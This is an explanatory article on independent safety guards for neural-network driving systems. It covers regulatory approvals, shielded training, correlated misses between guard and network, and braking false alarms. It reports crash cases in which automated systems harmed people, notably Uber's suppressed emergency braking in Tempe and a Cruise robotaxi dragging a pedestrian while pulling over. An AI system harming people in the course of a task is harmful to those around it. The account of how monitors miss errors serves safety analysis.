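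Tesla has since accepted tighter terms. In November, RDW approved a lower cap on how far the system may exceed the speed limit, 10% instead of 50% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h and now get earlier warnings when they look away (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The new speed cap is a fixed numerical limit on the behaviour of an end-to-end network, so the two can in principle be combined. Neither RDW nor Traficom mentions the lateral limit in explaining the approval, so it is unclear whether Tesla got that exemption.

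By early December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval. Finland did so on 10 November (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). Germany has not, although its transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). Member states may vote on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, and if the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. In a letter quoted by Jakobi, the European Commission writes that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary.

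The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, has asked RDW for evidence of benefits beyond those of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems already required in new EU cars. ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* also asks how the monitoring system determines that a driver's hands are available. The request for evidence is sensible because, if most of the benefit came from those simpler systems, that would be an argument for guards rather than for replacing them with training.

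### Waymo's objection, and a reply

Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, publicly criticised the approach in August 2026. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said purely end-to-end systems fall short of the company's safety standard when so many cars are on the road, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said even the best models hallucinate, and a car can't try again the way a user can reload a web page. Waymo says it tried the same tools as its competitors and found too few safety guardrails.

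Waymo's view carries weight because the company has more experience of driverless operation than its competitors. But it also has a commercial interest, as Axios notes, because the standards it recommends favour a company with years of testing behind it. Thirumalai gave Axios a conclusion without figures, so nobody outside the company can check how often the unguarded systems failed, or whether a newer network would fail as often.

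Tesla's supporters can argue that safety can be measured directly with a large fleet, which is a better reply than pointing to Waymo's motives. The case for guards depends heavily on the claim that nobody can test a network thoroughly enough. At 30 miles an hour, one fatal accident per million hours is one per 30 million miles. A fleet that drives 1.9 billion miles a year, as Tesla's did under supervision in North America, would have more than 60 such accidents at that rate. If it had 20, the improvement would be clear, whether or not anyone could explain the network or prove anything about it.

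That reply works for the supervised system, in which people and the network share the driving. It doesn't apply to a robotaxi, because the supervised crash record leaves out the crashes that a person prevented. To measure the network alone, a company has to remove the person, and passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while it collects the data. Each new version of the software also starts with no record of its own, and Tesla's European figures mix several versions. A guard that has passed its own tests gives some protection while the company collects data, even if the network later turns out not to have needed it.

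### Using the guard as a teacher

Some researchers use a guard to train the network, which could make the network safer even if they remove the guard afterwards. The idea suits reinforcement learning, in which a network receives a numerical reward for good results. Its commands are nearly random at the start, so it crashes often and spends much of its training in situations that a competent driver would never reach.

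In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed placing a guard, which they call a shield, between the learner and its surroundings. Engineers write a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, and a program uses these to compute which actions leave the learner able to keep following the rule. The shield can either give the network a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Either way, the network can experiment without breaking the rule, provided the model is accurate.

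When the shield replaces a command, the designer has to decide what the network should learn from it. A simple scheme deducts a penalty $p$ from the ordinary reward $r$:

$$r_{\text{training}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the guard passed the command} \\ r - p & \text{if the guard changed it} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the network accelerates towards a slower car and the guard brakes instead. If the network isn't penalized for being overridden, it gets the same reward as if it had braked, so training doesn't teach it to brake. It comes to depend on the guard and would hit the car ahead without it. A penalty pushes the network towards proposing safe commands. But it also teaches the network to avoid safe commands that the guard would override, so an overly cautious guard will make the network too cautious. Elluswamy's objection to hand-written rules then applies to the training as well.

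Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, tested the version with penalties. In their 2019 work they had collected the guard's interventions first and retrained the network afterwards. Now the network learned from each intervention as it drove. The guard again used time headway and time to collision, and required at least this much braking, as a share of full braking:

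| Headway | Required braking | Time to collision | Required braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.6 s | none | above 2.5 s | none |
| 1.6 s | 20% | 2.5 s | 0%, then rising |
| 1.0 s | 50% | 1.5 s | 50% |
| 0.5 s or less | 100% | 1.0 s or less | 100% |

Between these points the requirement rises steadily. In the car-following case, both measures are above the thresholds, so the guard passes the command. If the network kept accelerating for about 1.1 seconds, the headway would fall to 1.6 seconds. The guard would then brake at 20%, and in training the network would also receive a penalty.

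The networks practised staying two seconds behind another car on a straight simulated motorway, in up to 5,000 drives of at most five minutes each. The car ahead made an emergency stop about once an hour, and the road's grip varied from drive to drive. Kuutti and colleagues trained a well-tuned network and a smaller, weaker one, each with and without the guard. They then switched the guard off and tested all the networks, both in ordinary traffic and in situations designed to cause a crash.

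The guard prevented the collisions that normally happen during training, and the networks learned faster with it. They also drove more safely after the researchers removed it than networks that had trained without it. The difference was greatest for the weaker network, which could not learn to drive by reinforcement learning alone but drove without collisions after training with the guard. So networks can avoid becoming dependent on the guard, which is what designers worry about, at least in a task this simple. The network drove in one lane behind one car and received a few exact measurements. The guard's two formulas covered nearly everything that could go wrong in that task, but a network would learn nothing from them about cyclists or blocked junctions.

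The chassis guard of Xiong and colleagues also worked much better with a network that had trained alongside it. But they tested that network only with the guard on, so the result doesn't show how it would drive without one. An engineer who trains a network this way should leave the guard in the car unless a test with the guard switched off, like the one by Kuutti and colleagues, shows that the network can drive safely without it.

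## Does the guard notice what the network missed?

In the car-following case, the driving network may accelerate towards the slower car because it has not detected that car. If so, and if the guard takes its distances from the network's own list of objects, the car is missing from the guard's data too. The RSS formula then has no car to apply to, the backup controller has nothing to stop for, and the barrier function has no gap to protect, so all of them pass the command. Their proofs are still correct, but each one assumes an accurate description of the scene.

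The important figure is therefore the guard's miss rate on objects that the network also missed, which can be far higher than its overall miss rate. Suppose the network misses an object once in 10,000 encounters and the guard once in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in 10 million encounters. But if the guard misses 30% of what the network missed, perhaps because both have trouble with dark clothing at night, both miss the same object three times in 100,000 encounters, which is 300 times as often. Testing the guard alone would not reveal this, because it still misses only one object in 1,000 overall.

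Statisticians usually describe the overlap with a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, use it to work out how often two systems fail together. If one fails with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the probability that both fail is

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

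In the example, a correlation of only 0.09 is enough to produce the 30% overlap, so the guard reduces the network's misses by a factor of about three instead of a thousand.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. The software tracked her from then on, but kept changing its classification:

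| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | vehicle or unknown, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
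| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

The software then waited one second, a delay Uber had programmed for emergencies that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden increase in braking. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the human operator could take over. Uber told the investigators it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. But no alert sounded when the delay began, and the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up only about a second before the impact. When the delay ended, braking could no longer prevent the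 crash, so the design still ruled out hard braking. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 17 m/s.

The recorded speeds show that removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police estimated that it could brake at 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. Real brakes take a moment, so the car might still have hit her, but at low speed. However, Uber also let braking build up no faster than 5 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the car would still have hit her at about 15 m/s.

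The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems were incompatible, not because of false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands.

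Volvo later simulated what its brake would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The brake came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 4.5 m/s (about 10 mph). Volvo assumed perfect sensors, however, and was assessing its own brake. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the upper limit NTSB gives for the brake's pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a track, using the same car model at the same speed and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The brake would probably have made the crash much less severe, and may well have prevented it.

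Uber's delay relied on an attentive operator to cover the gap, and its decision to switch off Volvo's brake relied on Uber's own software. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system still under development, but criticises Uber for removing one layer of protection after another. A fixed delay is a particularly poor way to reduce false alarms, because it holds back correct alarms for just as long. A one-second delay is tolerable when the guard recognises a hazard five seconds ahead, but leaves only 0.2 seconds to act when the guard recognises it 1.2 seconds ahead.

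Uber later removed the delay, let the braking build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay enabled. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. This is some evidence that the delay was unnecessary at low speeds, but nobody has shown the same for the speed at which the crash happened.

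### Sensors and solid objects

A guard with its own sensor can catch mistakes that come from the network's sensors. For example, low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. But some faults affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) names three categories of fault that can undermine redundancy. They include software faults, which can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults, which can shift everything a sensor measures while the sensor seems to work normally. If the assumed direction of a sensor is wrong by one degree, a car 100 metres ahead will appear 1.7 metres too far to one side, which is about half a lane. If a technician aligns the camera and the radar to the same wrong reference, their measurements will agree even though both are wrong.

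Different kinds of sensor also provide different information. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failures it covers rather than by the number of sensors. A radar can confirm that there is a wall ahead but not that a traffic light is red, so a guard with a camera and a radar has two sources for its stopping-distance rule but only one for its red-light rule.

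Detecting any solid object, whatever its class, would have addressed the mistake in Tempe more directly. The sensors measured the woman's position for over five seconds, and a guard doesn't need to know whether something is a bicycle or a vehicle to avoid hitting it. The radar check in the neuro-symbolic guard for TransFuser works this way. But a check limited to objects already in the car's lane would have reacted about 1.5 seconds before impact, hardly sooner than Volvo's brake. To react earlier, a guard also has to measure which way the object is moving and keep that measurement when the classification changes.

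Uber made this change after the crash. In its own simulation of the events in Tempe, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new software also recognised the woman as a pedestrian and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better tracking alone.

A guard that ignores an object's class may brake for something the car could safely drive over. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of large metal plates on the road, which can confuse a radar.

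### Toyota's throttle, and sharing a processor

Even a guard with perfect information is useless if it stops running when the system it checks fails. This problem came up in a dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle, after drivers reported cars accelerating on their own. In 2011, NASA engineers who had studied the system for the US road-safety regulator said they had found no electronic fault that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration, but that this did not rule one out.

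Two years later, the software expert Michael Barr testified against Toyota in an Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash in a Camry. He had examined the source code and said that a single task (a part of the program that the processor runs as a unit) both set the throttle and contained many of the failsafes. If corrupted memory stopped that task, the throttle could stay open and those failsafes would stop too. The jury found against Toyota, which denied that its software was to blame and then settled the case.

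The two accounts are compatible. NASA did not find a fault that explained the reports, and Barr described a way the system could fail but could not show that this had happened on the road. Whatever caused the crashes, a guard that shares a task with the system it checks will miss every fault that stops the task, because the guard stops too. Running the guard as a separate task on the same processor is better, but a fault in the processor can still stop both.

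The separate chips in the E-Gas concept and on openpilot's panda avoid this problem. If the computer running openpilot's network crashes, the panda can still block messages. But separate hardware only protects against faults in the computer. If two processors work from the same list of objects and a pedestrian is missing from it, both will miss the pedestrian.

### Separately trained networks

If the guard interprets images with a neural network, engineers can train that network separately from the driving network. Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much this helps, using small networks that classified handwritten letters or simple photographs. They trained the networks in pairs and varied whether each pair shared training data, structure and method of setting starting values.

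The correlation between the two networks' errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs when they shared training data, and about 0.58 and 0.65 when they were trained on different data. Changing the networks' structure or starting values made almost no difference. In the letter test with nothing shared, each network was wrong about 10% of the time. The correlation implies that when one was wrong, the other was also wrong in about 62% of cases.

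The researchers also imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation between the networks' errors was only about 0.25. This suggests that different views of a scene reduce the correlation more than different software does, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. A camera and a radar also differ more than two camera angles do. But driving scenes may contain difficulties, such as heavy rain, that affect every sensor to some degree.

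Even though the two networks were trained separately, their errors coincided almost perfectly on the images where both were most confident. Some of these images may have been mislabeled. But if a driving network is confidently wrong, a second network of the same kind may well be too, so a guard that depends on a network's confidence could miss the error.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to make different mistakes. In the letter test, reducing the correlation between mistakes to below 0.3 lowered average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A milder version of the training improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. So engineers can gain a little this way, but the networks' mistakes will still be far from independent.

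### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, which developed RSS, designed its self-driving system so that the cameras build one complete model of the surroundings and the radar and lidar (laser scanning) separately build another. In many other cars, the sensors contribute different details to a single model. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production system combines both sets of sensors and relies mainly on the cameras.

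This should prevent the mistake in the opening example, because a car missing from the camera model can still appear in the radar-lidar model. According to Electronics360, the system applies RSS to each model separately, so the two channels still share the same rule. If RSS assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s² and an icy road allows only 2 m/s², the safe distance will be too short in both.

Mobileye also argues in *AV safety demands true redundancy* that the separation makes testing easier, because the company can validate each channel on tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. To show a failure rate with 95% confidence, engineers must test for about three times the average interval between failures without seeing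 one. That is 30,000 hours for each channel, compared with 300 million hours for the combined system.

The saving depends entirely on the channels failing independently. With a correlation of 0.01, both fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests. To justify the multiplication, engineers would have to show that the correlation is no more than about 0.0001. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, or roughly 270 million hours in this example.

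That objection applies to the testing argument, not the design. Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 are still far safer than either alone, provided that the car responds when either one detects a danger. But the car then also responds to the false alarms of both. If each channel has one every 100 hours, the car brakes needlessly about once every 50 hours.

### When the network improves

The overlap also changes when engineers retrain the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in the CARLA simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). Their guard had most of the kinds of independence described above. It used a lidar that the driving network did not, conventional software instead of a neural network, and a braking rule that applied to any obstacle.

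They saved five versions of the driving network during its training and ran each on 2,400 simulated trips without the guard, until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same trips with the guard, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The replay shows directly which crashes the guard would have prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training:

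| Traffic | Network version | Crashes per km without guard | Share prevented by guard | Crashes per km with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version was much safer without the guard, but the guard prevented a smaller share of its crashes. In the heavier traffic, the car with the guard crashed 18% more often after the network improved.

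Suppose, for example, that a network causes 80 dangerous situations that are easy for the guard, which resolves 90% of them, and 20 hard ones, of which it resolves 20%. The guard prevents 76 crashes out of 100. If further training removes 60 of the easy situations, the same guard prevents 22 crashes out of 40, or 55%. The car is still safer, with 18 crashes instead of 24. It becomes less safe only if the new network also creates more hard situations, as the fifth version evidently did in heavy traffic.

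Terrosi and colleagues warn against applying their figures to real cars. Their networks crashed every few kilometres at best, and a mature system might behave differently. The share of crashes prevented also doesn't measure detection alone, because the guard sometimes detected an obstacle but failed to stop in time. But *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes the same effect in a robot-learning experiment, where a fixed monitor detected a smaller fraction of the errors that remained after the robot improved.

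One of the main advantages claimed for a separate guard is that engineers do not have to check its code again when they replace the network. These results limit that advantage, because engineers still have to measure how many of the new network's mistakes the guard catches. Terrosi and colleagues show that multiplying the fifth network's crash rate without the guard by the share of the second network's crashes that the guard failed to prevent would have underestimated the fifth network's real crash rate with the guard by 39%.

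### Counting the misses they share

The most useful measurement would be the share of the network's dangerous mistakes that the guard also misses. Engineers could collect many of these mistakes from recorded driving, run the guard on the same recordings, and count late detections as misses. For mistakes that change what happens next, they would need to replay the drive in simulation with and without the guard, as Terrosi and colleagues did.

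Looking for the network's mistakes only where it disagrees with the guard would leave out the cases that both missed. The search needs another source of truth, such as people reviewing the recordings or an extra sensor that neither system uses. Later images from the same drive also help, because an object that is hard to recognise at 80 metres is often obvious at 10.

If the guard catches every mistake in a sample of 30 network mistakes, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of such mistakes. If it catches all of them in a sample of 300, that limit falls to about 1%. With 3,000 it falls to about 0.1%, the share expected in the opening example if the guard and the network fail independently. A network that misses one object in 10,000 would need 30 million encounters to produce 3,000 misses. A large fleet can supply that many recorded encounters, and using them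 puts nobody at risk. Engineers would have to repeat the count for each new network. They would also have to report results for night, bad weather and unfamiliar objects separately, since a good average could hide one condition in which the guard misses many of the same objects as the network.

Evaluations should also report the guard's drawbacks. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much safety the monitor adds, how much danger remains, and how much the monitor reduces the system's availability.

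A shared-miss rate near 0.1% would justify multiplying the two failure rates in the opening example. At 40%, roughly what Terrosi and colleagues found for their most trained network, the guard would still prevent more than half the crashes, but most of the car's safety would have to come from the network. Waymo has enough recorded driving to measure this rate for its validation layer, but has not published a result.

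## When does blocking a command cause harm?

The harm from rejecting a harmless command depends on what the guard does instead. Suppose the network in the car-following case was about to change lanes, so no intervention was needed. If the guard replaces the acceleration of 1 m/s² with zero, the car is 1 m/s slower after one second than the network intended, and nobody will notice. If the guard brakes at 6 m/s² for that second, the car slows by 22 km/h, and a vehicle close behind could hit it.

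### One false alarm in a million checks

A guard that checks commands ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one harmless command in a million, it intervenes without need about once every 28 hours. Suppose the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the guard catches every one. The guard then makes 36 false interventions for each justified one. (At 30 miles an hour, the emergency brake activations that Tesla logged with its network driving work out at roughly one every 930 hours, false alarms included.)

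This calculation wrongly treats the checks as independent. Two checks a tenth of a second apart use almost the same scene, so a guard that misclassifies a metal plate as an obstacle will probably do so several times in a row. If false rejections come in runs of ten, the same error rate produces one run every 278 hours, or 3.6 false interventions for each justified one. But each intervention then lasts a second, long enough to slow the car considerably.

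For the same reason, making the guard wait for three rejections in a row before it intervenes helps only a little. The wait prevents false interventions caused by isolated glitches, but not those caused by the metal plate. It also delays every justified intervention by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels four metres.

The ratio alone doesn't settle whether a guard is worth having. It reduces harm overall only if

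$$N_f\,h_f < N_t\,h_t$$

where $N_f$ is the number of false interventions and $h_f$ the average harm each one does, and $N_t$ and $h_t$ are the number of justified interventions and the harm each one prevents. At 36 to 1, the average false intervention must do less than a 36th of the harm that a justified one prevents. A guard that eases off the throttle will meet that condition easily. For one that brakes hard on a busy motorway, somebody has to measure it.

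### What emergency braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking provides the most evidence, because it is a guard over a human driver and millions of cars have it. The largest recent study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 41.8% for fatal or serious ones. Newer systems did better, with an overall reduction of 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023 compared with 45.5% for 2015 to 2017. Pedestrian emergency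 braking reduced injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 8.5%.

These are large benefits, but the study's method can't reveal the harm from unnecessary braking. PARTS did not know how far each car had driven, so it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic. Leaving out its statistical adjustments, the estimate is

$$E = 1 - \frac{S_1/R_1}{S_0/R_0}$$

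where $S$ counts the crashes in which the car struck the vehicle ahead and $R$ those in which a vehicle struck it from behind. The subscript 1 stands for cars with emergency braking and 0 for cars without. The method assumes that emergency braking has no effect on $R$. If needless braking caused more cars to be hit from behind, $R_1$ would rise and so would $E$, and the harm would look like extra benefit. With a 20% rise in $R_1$, for example, a measured reduction of 49% would correspond to a true one of about 39%. PARTS cites comparisons based on mileage in support of its assumption.

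The 20% figure comes from an older study that avoided the problem by counting crashes per insured vehicle. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used crash reports from 22 states for 2010 to 2014. Cars with a collision warning and emergency braking struck the vehicle ahead 50% less often but were struck from behind 20% more often. If cars without the system strike and are struck equally often, 200 such crashes, 100 of each kind, would become 170 (50 and 120), a net reduction of 15%.

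That increase is not necessarily due to false alarms, since a car that stops hard for a good reason can also be hit from behind. Cars with a simpler system that worked only at low speed were struck 12% less often than cars without it. The risk has probably fallen since then, because more of the cars behind can now brake automatically. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), carmakers now fit emergency braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

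Early crash reports from self-driving test cars in California also raised the suspicion that needless braking was causing rear-end collisions. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that 62% of the crashes were rear-end collisions, mostly with the self-driving car in front, compared with about 30% of crashes between ordinary cars. The higher share could also arise without needless braking. If a self-driving car avoided three quarters of all other crashes but none of the rear-end ones, the share would rise from 30% to about 63% with no extra collisions. The researchers prefer this kind of explanation.

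### Investigations and a recall

NHTSA has investigated several car models for braking without cause. In April 2024, it upgraded the largest case, which covers the Honda Accord and CR-V, to an engineering analysis, the step it must take before it can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024). It upgraded a second Honda case, covering the Insight and Passport, in January 2025. In June 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

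| Investigation | Vehicles | Reports | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord and CR-V | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 |

In the first Honda case there was one crash for every 61 complaints, and in the second, one for every 158 reports. Those ratios almost certainly exaggerate the danger of a single false activation, because a driver who has crashed is much more likely to complain than one who was only startled. The Tesla crash rate was much lower, at fewer than one in 8,600 unexpected brakings, if those 25,900 reports were representative. But many of them may describe mild slowing by the driver-assistance system rather than emergency braking, because most came through the manufacturer and the investigation covered unexpected braking in general.

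A software update can also suddenly make a guard worse. Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta in autumn 2021 because of false collision warnings and unexpected braking, as TechYes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation* recounts. In October it recalled almost 12,000 cars over the fault. The update had disrupted communication between two chips in the car's computer, and the software then misjudged other vehicles' speeds. NHTSA received at least 107 complaints from November to January, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. Other causes of the fault may have remained, or the publicity may have led more drivers to report it.

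### The US rule on emergency braking

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires automatic emergency braking on every new car and light truck, and the dispute over it is mostly about false alarms. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and confirmed it with small changes that November. The braking must work at speeds of up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must stop without touching the target. The rule does not allow a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off.

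Two further tests check for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more in either test. These tests can expose a badly designed system but not a rare fault, because even 100 runs over the plate with no false activation would not rule out a rate of 3% per crossing.

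Carmakers argued that the no-contact requirement would make systems brake earlier, and so cause more unnecessary braking. Toyota pointed out that a system can't determine what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen noted that a pedestrian may step back on their own. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's association, submitted a simulation in which the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to a pedestrian who appeared from behind an obstruction, which is faster than a human driver following the car could react.

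NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the carmakers had no data showing that false alarms would become more frequent. That is a fair criticism of the simulation, which covered the consequences of a sudden stop but not how often one would happen without cause. But NHTSA acknowledged that it had no such data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate of false alarms would stay the same. NHTSA relied on a wide margin, with benefits 17 to 21 times the costs, and on its power to order recalls if particular systems performed badly. Recalls suit a fault specific to one model's software, but they come only after drivers have experienced the fault on the road.

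The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA explains that current systems still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light, and asks for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA completes the change.

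### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A justified intervention can also do harm if the fallback is wrong for the situation. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent provided a technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their reports. Times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

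| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi issues steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 8.3 m/s, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
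| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip causes the software to bring the car gradually to a stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about six metres at up to 3.4 m/s. It might have continued for 30 metres if her body had not made a wheel slip. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found that the car would not have hit the woman if it had braked 0.78 seconds before impact, even allowing for the delay of the brakes. But its worst decision was to pull over after it had stopped. Pulling over was a fallback meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

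A guard normally checks the network's commands but not its own fallback. The proof that the fallback is safe assumes a starting state in which no crash has happened and the car has accurate information about its surroundings. After an impact, neither assumption holds. The car may be damaged, and a person may be lying underneath it, where its laser scanners can't detect them. In the San Francisco crash, a check for obstacles between the car and the kerb could have found the route clear.

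Manoeuvres after a crash therefore need their own check. In ordinary driving, a car may move if it detects nothing in its way, but after hitting something it should stay where it is until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it. Koopman would require the car to know the position of every vulnerable road user before it moves. This car would have failed that check, because it had been tracking a pedestrian a few metres away and lost track of her just before the impact. Her legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software did not recognise them.

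Cruise employees described tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence of collisions as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". That may be a fair defence for failing to predict the first impact, but it doesn't excuse the second movement. A rule that keeps the car still after a collision works even if nobody foresaw how the collision would happen.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Koopman suspects that Cruise designed the car to clear the lane quickly because its robotaxis had drawn so much criticism for getting stranded in traffic. Stopped cars do cause harm. In the Fail2Drive simulation, the guard that made the car time out more often only lowered its score, but on a real street the same behaviour can hold up an ambulance.

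The most common danger is a collision with the vehicle behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the guard in the front car unnecessarily brakes it to a standstill. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s².

| Braking by the front car | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | cars come no closer than 14.6 m |
| 5 m/s² | cars come no closer than 5 m |
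| 6 m/s² | collision at 5 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | collision at 12 m/s |

The backup controller in the car-following case brakes at 6 m/s², enough to cause a collision here if it kept braking to a standstill. The barrier function never needed more than 2.7 m/s². This is a good argument for early, gentle corrections, even though they are more frequent. Guards with only forward sensors don't account for this difference. A guard with a rear sensor could choose the mildest braking that still avoids the obstacle, but avoiding a pedestrian should take priority over preventing minor damage to the car behind.

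A guard that blocks a command and brakes instead can cause harm by stopping the car in a dangerous place. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² takes 101 metres to stop. If the guarded car is standing in a motorway lane beyond a bend, 80 metres from where it first comes into view, the other car hits it at about 18 m/s. Stopping on a railway crossing can be the most dangerous option, because a train can't swerve and may need hundreds of metres to stop. The guard has to prevent the car from entering the crossing unless there is room on the far side, and once the car is on the rails, the fallback must be to drive off them instead of just braking.

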